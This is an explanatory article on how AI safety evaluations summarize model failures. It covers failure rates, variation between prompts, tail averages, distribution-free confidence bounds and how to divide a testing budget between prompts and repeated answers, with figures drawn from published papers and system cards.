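# Single Summary Scores and Whole Distributions in AI Safety Evaluation

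## What a safety score summarizes

A safety evaluation of an AI model measures how often the model does something its developers don't want it to do. Most of these evaluations test language models, which write text in reply to written requests called prompts. Testers send the model a set of prompts, a person or another program labels each answer as a failure or not, and the testers report the share of answers that failed or passed. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (August 2025) reports a harmless response rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 points, for Claude Opus 4.1 on requests that violate the company's policies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 99.79% for resisting instructions that an attacker has planted in material the model reads, up from 96.23%.

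The share of answers that the judge labels as harmful is the *failure rate*. When testers write prompts to cause failures, researchers call the same share the attack success rate. The attack success rate is the standard measure in red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its faults. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers in *What Counts as Attack Success?* and found that 66 of them used it.

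A failure rate is a *summary statistic*, a single number computed from a distribution, such as its average or its 99th percentile. One score can involve several layers of averaging. Claude Opus 4.1 failed 1.55% of the time in its default mode and 0.94% when it reasoned at length before answering, and its overall failure rate is the midpoint between the two. Each of those rates is itself an average over many prompts, some of which the model handles better than others.

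### Two levels of chance

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt on one try and give a harmful answer to the same prompt on the next. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) separate variation in the prompts a model receives during a safety test from variation in its answers to each prompt. They observe that most evaluations vary the prompts but sample only one or a few answers to each.

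Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, write the picture out as a small statistical model. Testers draw prompts from some source, such as a log of real conversations or a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). Prompt number i has its own failure probability, pᵢ, which is the chance that one sampled answer to it is a failure while the model, its settings and the judge stay the same. Each answer is then a yes-or-no draw:

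Yᵢⱼ = 1 (failure) with probability pᵢ, and 0 with probability 1 − pᵢ,

where j numbers the answers to that prompt. The true failure rate is the average of pᵢ over the whole source of prompts.

The probability pᵢ that a prompt produces the bad behavior can't be observed directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single answer either shows the behavior or does not, while pᵢ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With one answer per prompt, each prompt's observed failure rate has to be 0 or 1, a limitation that *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also stresses. A prompt with pᵢ = 0.02 will look safe 98 times out of 100 on average.

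*Heterogeneity* is the variation in failure probability between prompts. The *tail* of a distribution is the small part containing its most extreme values, which in a safety test are usually the worst prompts or outcomes. Jones and colleagues argue that the tail often accounts for much of the risk because it contains the prompts most likely to cause a failure.

A test uses only some of the possible prompts and only some of the possible answers, so its result will miss the true rate by a little. That gap is the *sampling error*, and the *standard error* is its typical size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For n prompts with one yes-or-no answer each and an observed rate r, the standard error is

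√(r(1 − r)/n).

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 answers fail. The failure rate is 1%, the standard error is about 0.31 points, and the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from about 0.4% to 1.6%. This calculation relies on an approximation that needs plenty of data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points, and the approximation is less accurate when failures are rare. If none of the 1,000 answers fails, the calculation gives a standard error of zero, even though the test can't prove that the model never fails.

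### What a rate can leave out

For one prompt with a yes-or-no outcome, the failure rate p determines the whole distribution. If 3% of answers fail, the other 97% succeed. The variance of a single outcome is p(1 − p), and the chance of seeing no failure in n separately sampled answers is (1 − p)ⁿ.

A failure rate can leave out information only if the prompts differ from one another, some failures are worse than others, or failures occur together.

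An average failure rate doesn't show how failures differ between prompts. A model that fails on 1 request in 100 may spread its failures evenly, or it may fail on every request in one rarely tested language and on no others. Broadwater and Broadwater ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark, AIRBench, through two small open models, first with 5 answers per prompt and then with 150. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, while the number of prompts that had failed at least once doubled from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five answers per prompt were enough to estimate the average but far too few to identify the dangerous prompts. The longer lists probably contain some false alarms, since the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers,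 and one wrong label in 150 is enough to put a prompt on the list.

Severity matters because a yes-or-no label gives every failure the same weight. Two models that each give ten unsafe answers per thousand have the same failure rate, even if one gives ten insults and the other gives nine insults and a working method for making a nerve agent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, measured severity on 620 prompts related to biological risk, using a second model to grade the harm in each answer. Of the unsafe answers from the older model o3, 42.7% were of moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 Thinking. These percentages are shares of the unsafe answers only, so they describe how severe the failures were, which the failure rate does not measure.

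Evaluators also choose how severe a harm must be to count as a "failure." Wan and colleagues converted one set of judgments on a scale from 1 to 5 into yes or no in two ways. Counting scores of 3 and above gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. A cutoff can even produce a rate of zero when some harm remains. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) studied AI agents that use software tools and found that a filter on the tools reduced the attack success rate to zero. One episode, 2% of the total, still reached level 4 on the study's severity scale because the agent used a different channel.

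Failures can also happen together. Suppose 1,000 offices use the same model, and each office has a 1% chance of a serious failure each day. If the offices fail independently, about ten fail each day, and seldom more than twenty. If the failures all come from one shared fault, no office fails on 99 days out of 100, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. A tester who checks one office a day will find a 1% failure rate either way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and how a fault in one model can spread to everything that depends on it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) makes the same argument about AI agents built on similar models.

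Results can depend on one another in a test as well as in deployment. In DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, many questions refer to the same passage, so a model that misreads the passage tends to get several questions wrong. Miller found that accounting for this dependence raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A safety test made of many rewordings of a few harmful requests has the same problem, so it provides less information than its number of prompts suggests.

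### Two models that both score 1%

In a simple example, two models differ only in how their failures are spread across prompts. Model A fails 1% of the time on every prompt, while model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest.

Now draw a prompt at random and sample one answer. Model A fails with probability 0.01. Model B fails with probability 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0, which is also 0.01. If the tester draws each prompt independently, the number of failures among n prompts follows exactly the same distribution for both models. No statistical test on those yes-or-no labels can tell A from B, however many prompts the tester uses. (Someone who read the failing prompts and found that they all concerned one subject would have good reason to suspect B, but that is information from outside the labels.)

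Sampling a second answer to each prompt reveals the difference between the models. Model A fails a given prompt twice with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Model B fails a randomly drawn prompt twice with probability 1 in 100, because it always fails again on any prompt it has failed once.

| Expected result with 1,000 prompts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer each: failures | 10 | 10 |
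| Two answers each: total failures | 20 | 20 |
| Two answers each: prompts that fail twice | 0.1 | 10 |
| Two answers each: prompts that fail exactly once | 19.8 | 0 |

Each prompt's pair of results distinguishes the models, although the total number of failures still does not. One pair with a failure and a success is enough to rule out B, and A would produce about twenty such pairs.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) prove the general version in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. If a tester takes t answers per prompt, the results carry no information about the distribution of the pᵢ beyond its first t moments, meaning the averages of p, p², and so on up to pᵗ. With one answer per prompt, the tester can learn only the average of p. With two, the tester can also learn the average of p², which is 0.0001 for A and 0.01 for B. The paper illustrates this with many coins, each flipped twice. If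 heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails each turn up about a quarter of the time, almost all the coins must be close to fair, because a mixture of biased coins with the same average would produce more matching pairs.

Two answers per prompt are enough to distinguish A from B because the models are extreme cases. A has no variation between prompts, and B has as much as a 1% average rate allows. Real models lie somewhere between, where different distributions can share both averages, and a tester needs more answers per prompt to separate them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports a similar contrast in real models. A group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks. On the task with questions about small tables of data, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but their accuracy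 varied a lot from question to question, as in model B. On the task with questions about whether arguments are logically valid, accuracy varied less between questions and the answers to each were less consistent, which is closer to A.

Angell and colleagues found that two models with the same safety score can differ when tested on many answers per request. On 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when the testers took a single answer made of the most likely word at every step. When the testers took 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. I would not rely heavily on the exact figures.

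If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then with 10,000 tries per request it would put about 63% of safe requests on the list.

A and B both score 1%, but they call for different responses. A developer can repair B by finding the prompts that break it, but A has no specific set of prompts to fix. An attacker who keeps resending a prompt will eventually make A fail on any prompt, but B will fail on only 1 prompt in 100. This difference shows up in ASR@k, the expected share of prompts on which at least one of k attempts causes a failure.

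### A score averaged over networks

Safety researchers also use a score that estimates how complex a trained neural network is. A network's behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and its loss measures how badly it fits its data. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) measures the network's effective complexity around its trained parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a low LLC means many nearby parameter settings have a similarly low loss. Researchers estimate the LLC by comparing the average loss at sampled nearby settings with the loss at the trained setting, as in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). Like a failure rate, this estimate reduces a distribution to one number, but it samples parameter settings instead of prompts. The average leaves out more here than it does for failures, because loss is a matter of degree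 rather than a yes or no. The samples also come from an approximate sampler, an algorithm whose draws only roughly follow the intended distribution, and *From Global to Local* (2025) found that some samplers estimate the LLC better than others. An average can be nearly right even when the draws are wrong in other ways, so a researcher has to ask whether a claim needs only the average or the distribution too.

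### Accuracy and relevance

It helps to keep two questions apart: how accurately a tester knows the number, and whether it is the right number for the decision.

A standard error captures only part of the error in a safety score. Wan and colleagues gave the same 520 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to several automated judges. One judge's labels implied an attack success rate of 1.9% and another's implied 7.7%. Collecting more answers would reduce the sampling error in both rates but would not remove the difference between the judges.

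A score's relevance depends on what it is used for. OpenAI built some of the tests in its GPT-6 Astra card around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Running ten times as many of those prompts would give a more precise error rate for hard cases but still no estimate for ordinary ones. NIST similarly distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the larger population those questions represent. The same average can estimate both, but the uncertainty is larger for the population because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. If one catastrophic answer matters more than a hundred rude ones, the decision may require a tail average, which is the mean loss among the worst cases, instead of a rate.

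Estimating a failure rate more precisely does not change what it measures. With a million prompts and one answer to each, a tester could estimate the 1% failure rate of model A or model B to within about 0.02 percentage points and still have no evidence of which model it was.

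## Choosing the summary from the decision it must serve

Some decisions don't depend on whether a model is A or B. Suppose a company is deciding how many people to hire to handle complaints about bad answers, and each complaint takes about the same amount of work. The company needs the expected number of failures, which is the same for both models.

### When the average is enough

If every failure does the same amount of harm, total harm is proportional to the number of failures:

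expected harm = Q × p̄ × c,

where Q is the number of queries, p̄ is the failure rate averaged over those queries, and c is the harm from one failure. A service that answers 10 million queries a day and fails on 1 in 100,000 should expect 10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100 failures a day.

The expected number of failures doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. It is 100 whether the failures are spread evenly over all prompts or concentrated in a few, and whether they happen independently or all at once. Small errors in the estimated rate also have small effects. If the estimate is 10% too high, the company plans for 110 complaints instead of 100.

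*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* uses this formula to turn test results into incident counts. The method, APST, sends each prompt to a model repeatedly. In the main comparison, each model received 90 prompts from the AIRBench benchmark, 100 times each, at temperature zero, the setting at which word choice is least random. Gemma 3N E4B failed in 19.50% of its answers and GPT-OSS-20B in 7.82%, which the paper converts to 19,504 and 7,821 expected failures per 100,000 queries.

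Those counts depend heavily on what the judge treats as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B, per 100,000 | GPT-OSS-20B, per 100,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Harmful content, or no clear refusal of a harmful request | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Either of these, or incoherent text | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

Most of GPT-OSS-20B's failures were incoherent text, which probably hurts its users much less than harmful instructions would. Adding the two kinds of failure together makes sense only if they do equal harm.

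The formula is also accurate only if the tested prompts and settings match the ones in use. The 90 prompts came from 18 categories of risk, such as fraud and weapons, so the counts describe 100,000 queries of that kind, not a normal day's traffic. Settings matter too, since GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% to about 3% when the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8. The paper says the formula also assumes independent answers, but this is stricter than necessary, because dependence between answers changes how much the count varies from day to day but not its expected value.

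These results are weak evidence that a few answers per prompt give a misleading average, though the paper presents them as a warning about tests that take so few. Three answers per prompt estimate the same average as 100 do, but with more sampling error. With three, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989, which makes them look almost equally safe. Under the same scoring rule, the 100-answer results give about 0.88 for Gemma and 0.92 for GPT-OSS-20B. Gemma's two scores differ by about six standard errors, far too much for sampling error to explain, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

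### When the average is not enough

If one failure would be a catastrophe, the decision turns on the chance that it happens at all. For Q independent queries that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^Q. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day with a 1-in-a-million chance of harm on each. The expected number of harmful answers is one a day, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. When the expected number is small, the two figures nearly coincide: an expected 0.01 catastrophes a day means a chance of about 1% each day. Over a year, that grows to about 97%. (Repeated attempts on a single target need a different calculation, which comes in "Predicting the result of many attempts from a few".)

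A mean can also hide how severe the worst losses are. Suppose one system causes a loss of 1 every time it is used, and another causes no loss in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a loss of 1,000 in the remaining case. The mean loss is 1 for both, but the mean loss over the worst 0.1% of cases is 1 for the first system and 1,000 for the second. A company that can absorb many small losses but would go bankrupt after a large one should care a great deal about this difference.

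Many evaluations don't collect the data needed to see it. Only 21 of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed reported harm scores, and 23 didn't define harm.

Failures can also cluster in time. Suppose the service with 100 expected failures a day has staff who can review 150 reports a day. If the failures are independent, most days have between 80 and 120, and about one day in a million has more than 150. If instead a faulty update switches off a filter for one day a year and causes all 36,500 of the year's failures that day, the average is still 100 a day, but the staff would need about eight months to clear the backlog. The average count on the worst 1% of days is just under 130 with independent failures and 10,000 with the faulty update. A tester who samples the model on an ordinary day would see no failures in the faulty-update case.

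An average can also hide a group of users who bear most of the harm. If 1% of the service's queries are in one language and all 100 daily failures fall on them, 1 in 1,000 of those queries fails, a hundred times the overall rate. The same answer can be more dangerous for one person than for another. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has a judge rate how likely an answer is to harm the particular user, from 1 to 7, separately from the harm's severity. Advising someone with no income to take on major debt gets a 7 for likelihood. If the evaluator knows which groups matter, the simplest remedy is to report a failure rate for each.

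### Quantiles and tail averages

When nobody knows in advance where the harm will fall, the evaluator can summarize the worst cases directly. Let L be the loss in a randomly chosen case, and let F(x) be the share of cases with a loss of x or less. F is the *cumulative distribution function*, and it contains everything there is to know about how the losses are distributed. The *quantile* at level u is

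q(u) = the smallest x for which F(x) ≥ u.

The 99th percentile, for instance, is q(0.99), a loss that at most 1% of cases exceed. People in finance call this number the value at risk. The *tail average* is the mean loss among the worst share s of cases:

T(s) = (1/s) × ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − s to 1.

In finance, it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). When s = 1, the formula covers every case and gives the ordinary mean.

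A quantile can miss a disaster. For the erratic system that loses 1,000 once in 1,000 cases, the 99th and 99.9th percentiles are both 0. Both are 1 for the steady system, so comparing quantiles would favor the erratic one. The tail average reflects the loss because it includes everything beyond the quantile. For the erratic system, T(0.01) is 100 and T(0.001) is 1,000.

Some papers define the tail average as the mean of all losses at or above the quantile. This agrees with the formula above when losses vary smoothly, but it can be badly wrong when many cases have the same loss. The erratic system's 99.9th percentile is 0 and all its losses are at or above 0, so this definition averages all of them and gives 1.

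A tail average of yes-or-no labels gives no information beyond the failure rate. If 1% of answers fail, the labels of the worst 5% always average 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. To learn more, the evaluator needs either graded losses or a failure probability for each prompt. Over the worst 1% of prompts, the average failure probability is 0.01 for model A and 1 for model B. Calculating these averages takes more than one answer per prompt.

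The tail average also offers some protection to groups that nobody has identified. Because T(s) is the mean loss over the worst share s of cases, no group that makes up at least that share can have a higher mean loss.

### How many losses fix a whole distribution

It seems natural that learning an entire distribution should take much more data than learning its average. By one measure it takes no more. Let Fₙ(x) be the share of n observed losses that are x or less. Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that the largest gap between Fₙ and the true F shrinks quickly as n grows, and Pascal Massart found the best constant for their inequality in 1990:

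P(the largest gap exceeds ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, ε and the right-hand side both equal 0.05. Then n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so 738 losses are enough.

Hoeffding's inequality is a standard bound for averages. For the mean of n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). This is the same expression, so it also requires 738 values. The match makes sense because the mean of a loss between 0 and 1 equals the area between the curve F and the line at height 1. If the estimated curve is off by at most 0.05 everywhere, the area is also off by at most 0.05.

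An evaluator who grades severity on a scale from 0 to 1 can use 738 graded answers to estimate the share of answers above every possible severity cutoff at once, each to within 5 percentage points. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to choose a cutoff first.

Both inequalities require independent draws and losses that the evaluator observes directly. A judge that mislabels answers breaks the second requirement. Draws from an approximate sampler cause a further problem for tail averages, discussed in "Checking a number that comes from an approximate sampler". Because both inequalities hold for every distribution, their margins of error are often wider than necessary. At a failure rate of 1%, the usual 95% interval from 738 answers is only about 0.7 percentage points either way.

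An error of 0.05 is far too large, however, for the worst 1 case in 1,000. The error is a share of cases, and it is fifty times the 0.001 share of interest. Even if all 738 observed losses are below 0.1, the inequality allows up to 5% of all cases to have the maximum loss of 1, so the average loss over the worst 0.1% could be anything up to 1. There is also a 48% chance that the sample contains no case from the worst 1 in 1,000. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 1.84 million losses, and the error would still be as large as the tail.

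### Bounding the tail from a sample

A sample estimates the ends of the curve more precisely than the middle, and evaluators can use this to narrow their margin of error. If evaluators sort 500 losses from smallest to largest, the true share of cases below the middle one varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 points for the largest. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality allows for the same error everywhere, so its margin is wider than necessary at the ends. The Berk-Jones statistic, introduced in 1979, gives a narrower margin there.

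Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, turned this into a general method. The input is a set of independent losses, a known maximum loss and a confidence level, such as 95%. The method then works as follows:

1. Sort the losses and calculate, for each one, a lower limit on the share of cases at or below it, so that all the limits hold together with 95% probability.
2. Join the limits into a staircase that lies below the true curve F, and assume the maximum loss for everything beyond the largest observation.
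3. Read the staircase sideways, which gives an upper limit on every quantile.
4. Average those upper limits over whichever quantiles matter.

With 95% probability, the true mean, quantiles and tail averages are all below their calculated limits, so an auditor can choose the measure after seeing the data. To compare m models, the user divides the allowed 5% chance of error by m.

Snell and colleagues tested the method on an image-recognition program that lists the objects in a photograph. They had 500 candidate settings for how confident the program must be before it lists an object. In each of 1,000 trials, they used 500 images to choose a setting and 1,500 others to check it. They then compared upper bounds on the average loss for the worst 10% of images. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gave a bound of 1.0, which guaranteed nothing because the loss ran from 0 to 1. The closely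 related Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound was 0.971, the Berk-Jones bound was 0.453, and a version that ignores the lower part of the curve gave 0.419. The actual average loss for those images was about 0.21.

The size of the error explains why the even-width bounds did so badly. After the correction for 500 candidates, the error in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov bound is about 0.096, so the calculation has to assign the maximum loss to about 9.6% of images, which is nearly all of the worst 10%.

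Even the best tail guarantee was twice the true value, whereas the best guarantee for the mean was 0.055 against a true value of 0.048. The tail guarantees were also looser than necessary, since none failed in 1,000 trials although the method allows failures in 5% of them. The image program is now outdated, but the bounds don't depend on what kind of model produced the losses.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) applied the same bounds to language models. The method chooses a system prompt, the instructions placed before each user's request. The developer supplies a list of candidate prompts, a sample of user queries, a loss for each answer, and a limit on some measure such as a quantile or a tail average. The method calculates an upper bound on the quantile function for each candidate and returns the candidates whose measure stays within the developer's limit. With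 95% probability, every returned prompt actually meets that limit.

One experiment tested a method for approving system prompts on 20 candidates, using 3,500 queries and Flan-T5-XXL, an early Google model. The method required 92.5% of answers to have a toxicity score of at most 0.05. On new queries, the system prompt with the best helpfulness score broke this limit, while the most helpful approved prompt stayed within it. The answer at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity was advice on bombing a roller coaster for the unapproved prompt and a definition of a honky-tonk bar for the approved one. However, the requirement doesn't limit how toxic the worst 7.5% of answers can be, and a developer worried about bombing advice would probably want such a limit.

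The guarantee also depends on users sending the same kinds of queries as those in the sample. In the paper's experiment, a limit of 0.00078 on median toxicity, calculated from ordinary queries, failed on queries that people had written to provoke harmful answers, where the actual median was 0.00083. A corrected method, which gives more weight to sample queries that resemble the new ones, produced a valid limit of 0.01541, about 19 times the actual median.

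Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, control the tail by filtering answers. They assume that human ratings of harm are reliable but expensive, so they filter with a program's cheaper ratings, which may be wrong. For each prompt in a sample, the model writes many answers, and both humans and the program rate them. The researchers then choose the most permissive cutoff on the program's score that keeps the tail average of the human ratings below a set limit. To be safe, they count the worst human rating among all the answers to a prompt that pass. In use, the system generates answers until one passes.

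The main version estimates only the tail average that matters, rather than bounding the whole quantile function, and adds a margin for sampling error. This gives a tighter result but a weaker guarantee, because the probability of staying within the limit reaches 95% only as the number of rated prompts grows large. Chen and colleagues also built versions with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz and Berk-Jones bounds, which hold for any number of prompts.

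They compared the three versions on 10,000 prompts, with 40 answers to each from Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model from Meta. They used 60% of the prompts to set the cutoff and the rest to check it. All three kept the tail average within the limit for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases. The main version came closest to the limit, so it rejected fewer answers and needed the least computation, and its advantage was largest for the worst 10%. An existing toxicity detector supplied the ratings in place of humans, and a deliberately biased copy of it supplied the program's ratings. The experiment shows that the statistics work when the two ratings disagree, but it can't show how well they would work with real people's disagreements.

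None of these experiments used a cutoff beyond the 95th percentile. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) criticizes Prompt Risk Control for testing on a fixed source of prompts, which shows how common a behavior is but loses resolution when the behavior is rare. The section "Testing for failures too rare to observe" covers methods for rare behaviors.

### Noise and the choice of cutoff

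A common objection to tail averages is that they are noisier than means, since they use only a small part of the data. The formula that Chen and colleagues use gives the standard error as

SD(max(L, q(1 − s))) / (s√n),

where SD is the standard deviation. Dividing by s makes the error 20 times larger for the worst 5% of cases. But the maximum in the formula replaces every ordinary loss with the same number, which removes most of the variation. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average over the worst 5% actually has less than half the standard error of the mean.

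When harm comes from rare, extreme cases, tail averages are very noisy, but so is the mean. The erratic system has a mean loss of 1. With 1,000 observations, the standard error of that mean is also 1, because the estimate depends on whether the sample happens to contain zero, one or two disasters. The average over the worst 1% is 100, with a standard error of 100, so both measures have the same error in proportion to their size.

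Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, provide real figures. They gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and had three language models, two of them also among the 11, rate each answer for bias, unfairness, unethical content and unreliability. They combined the ratings into one harm score with a mean and an average over the worst 5% of prompts for each model. Three of the models show the range of results:

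| Model | Mean score (95% interval) | Average over worst 5% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 (0.13 to 0.19) | 1.69 (1.31 to 2.00) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.21 (1.11 to 1.31) | 5.29 (4.95 to 5.61) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 (2.00 to 2.31) | 8.40 (6.89 to 10.17) |

The objection is correct that the tail averages have wider intervals, but the margins don't all grow as a share of the estimate. Llama's grows from about 7% to about 20%, while GPT-OSS-120B's shrinks from about 9% to about 6%. The tail averages were precise enough to separate 44 of the 55 pairs of models. The intervals don't cover every source of noise, though. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the worst 5% includes both prompts the model generally handles badly and prompts where it happened to give a bad answer.

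The paper is less convincing on whether the tail average changes decisions. Ranking the 11 models by tail average instead of by mean swaps only one neighboring pair, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper's example of a "decision flip" compares GPT-OSS-120B with DeepSeek-Chat, which rank seventh and eighth by both measures. Someone who only wanted to pick the safest model from this list could have used the mean. A tail average is more useful for a rule such as "reject any model whose worst 5% averages above 4", which can't be applied with the mean alone.

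Another objection is that the 5% cutoff is arbitrary. Moving it to the worst 10% or the worst 2.5% made little difference in this data, again changing the order of one pair. An evaluator can also average over a range of cutoffs, as Snell and colleagues did for quantiles between the 85th and 95th percentiles. Their guarantee was 0.182 and the actual value was 0.137, a much smaller gap than for the worst 10%. Their method also covers all quantiles at once, so the evaluator can publish the whole curve and let each reader choose a cutoff.

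The decision often suggests a cutoff. A company with enough staff to handle 150 complaints a day needs to know how often it will receive more than 150, and how many more. The amount of data is usually a harder constraint. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o mini succeeded 48% of the time, but only 2% of episodes, probably a single one, reached level 6 on the severity scale. An average over the worst 2% would then be based on that one episode. SHARP's worst 5% contains about 45 prompts. An evaluator would need 45,000 prompts to have that many in the worst 1 in 1,000.

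## Dividing a test budget between prompts and repeated answers

A tester with a budget for 5,000 answers could send 5,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts 50 times each. The two designs cost about the same but support different claims. The tester also has to decide whether the model gives a fixed answer to each prompt or samples its answers at random.

### One deterministic answer or several random ones

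A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely word, a method called *greedy decoding*, so a prompt should get the same answer every time. At higher temperatures, the software draws words at random and the answers vary. Greedy decoding is the most common choice in tests of how well models resist attacks, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025). It takes little compute and makes the test easy for other people to repeat.

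Unless the product runs at temperature zero, a greedy answer does not measure the average or the worst of what users receive. Suppose the first word of an answer determines whether the model refuses, and the model refuses a certain prompt 70% of the time. The greedy answer is a refusal, so the measured failure rate is 0%, although users get a harmful answer 30% of the time. If the model instead refuses 40% of the time, the greedy answer is harmful and the measured failure rate is 100%, although the true rate is 60%. If a model's failure probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 40% across prompts, it would fail 20% of the time in use, but a greedy test would find no failures.

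Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, compared greedy answers with random ones. One of their tests used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. An answer counted as a leak if it contained the keyword the question asked for. Judged by its greedy answers, the model seemed to have forgotten the material. With random answers, the upper confidence limit on the chance of a leak, which was higher than the observed leak rate, was above 10% for 38% of the questions. In another test, three small models answered harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The 1,024 random answers to a request were more toxic on average than the greedy answer.

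These models are now old, and the difference between greedy and random answers isn't always in that direction. On a benchmark about fictional authors, Scholten and colleagues found that for two methods of making a model forget information, the greedy score matched the average score of the random answers, though it didn't show how widely those answers varied.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a single answer gives a misleading label. Each of four open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labeled every answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer disagreed with the most common of the 20 labels about 7.5% of the time. When Larsen compared answers only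 with others at the same temperature, the disagreement was 1.3% for greedy answers and 9.7% at temperature 1.0.

Checking a single answer against the most common label is a lenient test. If a model complies with a prompt 6 times out of 20 and refuses the other 14 times, a single refusal counts as correct, even though nearly a third of the answers were harmful. The 1.3% figure compares greedy answers only with other greedy answers, so it shows that a greedy test is repeatable but not that it predicts what users will see at a higher temperature.

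Models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. At that setting, Llama gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Larsen suspects that small rounding differences in the graphics processors running the models cause this variation. Raising the temperature didn't always make answers more harmful on average. Compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, at 3.0%, perhaps because some answers were too incoherent to help anyone.

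The safest choice is therefore to test at the settings that users will get. If the first word of an answer determines the outcome and the tester can read the model's probability for that word, Miller recommends using that probability as the score, which removes the randomness of the answer. This doesn't work for models that reason at length before they answer.

### The variance of the average

Let n be the number of prompts and t the number of random answers to each. The observed rate for a prompt is the share of its t answers that failed, and the estimated failure rate is the average of the n observed rates.

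An observed rate varies partly because the tester could have drawn a different prompt. This contributes V, the variance of pᵢ between prompts. It also varies because the model could have answered the same prompt differently. A single yes-or-no outcome has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and averaging t of them divides this by t. If W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over all prompts, one observed rate has variance V + W/t. Averaging over n independent prompts divides that by n:

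variance of the estimated failure rate = V/n + W/(nt).

The standard error is the square root of this variance. Since nt is the total number of answers, a fixed budget holds W/(nt) constant, and the split between prompts and repeated answers affects only V/n. That term is smallest when each prompt is answered only once.

Suppose the mean failure rate p̄ is 0.1 and the standard deviation between prompts is 0.2, so V is 0.04. V and W always add up to p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.09 here, so W is 0.05. With 5,000 answers, the standard errors in percentage points are:

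| Design | If the prompts stand for a larger population | If these prompts are all that matters |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 prompts, 1 answer each | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| 2,500 prompts, 2 answers each | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 prompts, 5 answers each | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 100 prompts, 50 answers each | 2.0 | 0.32 |

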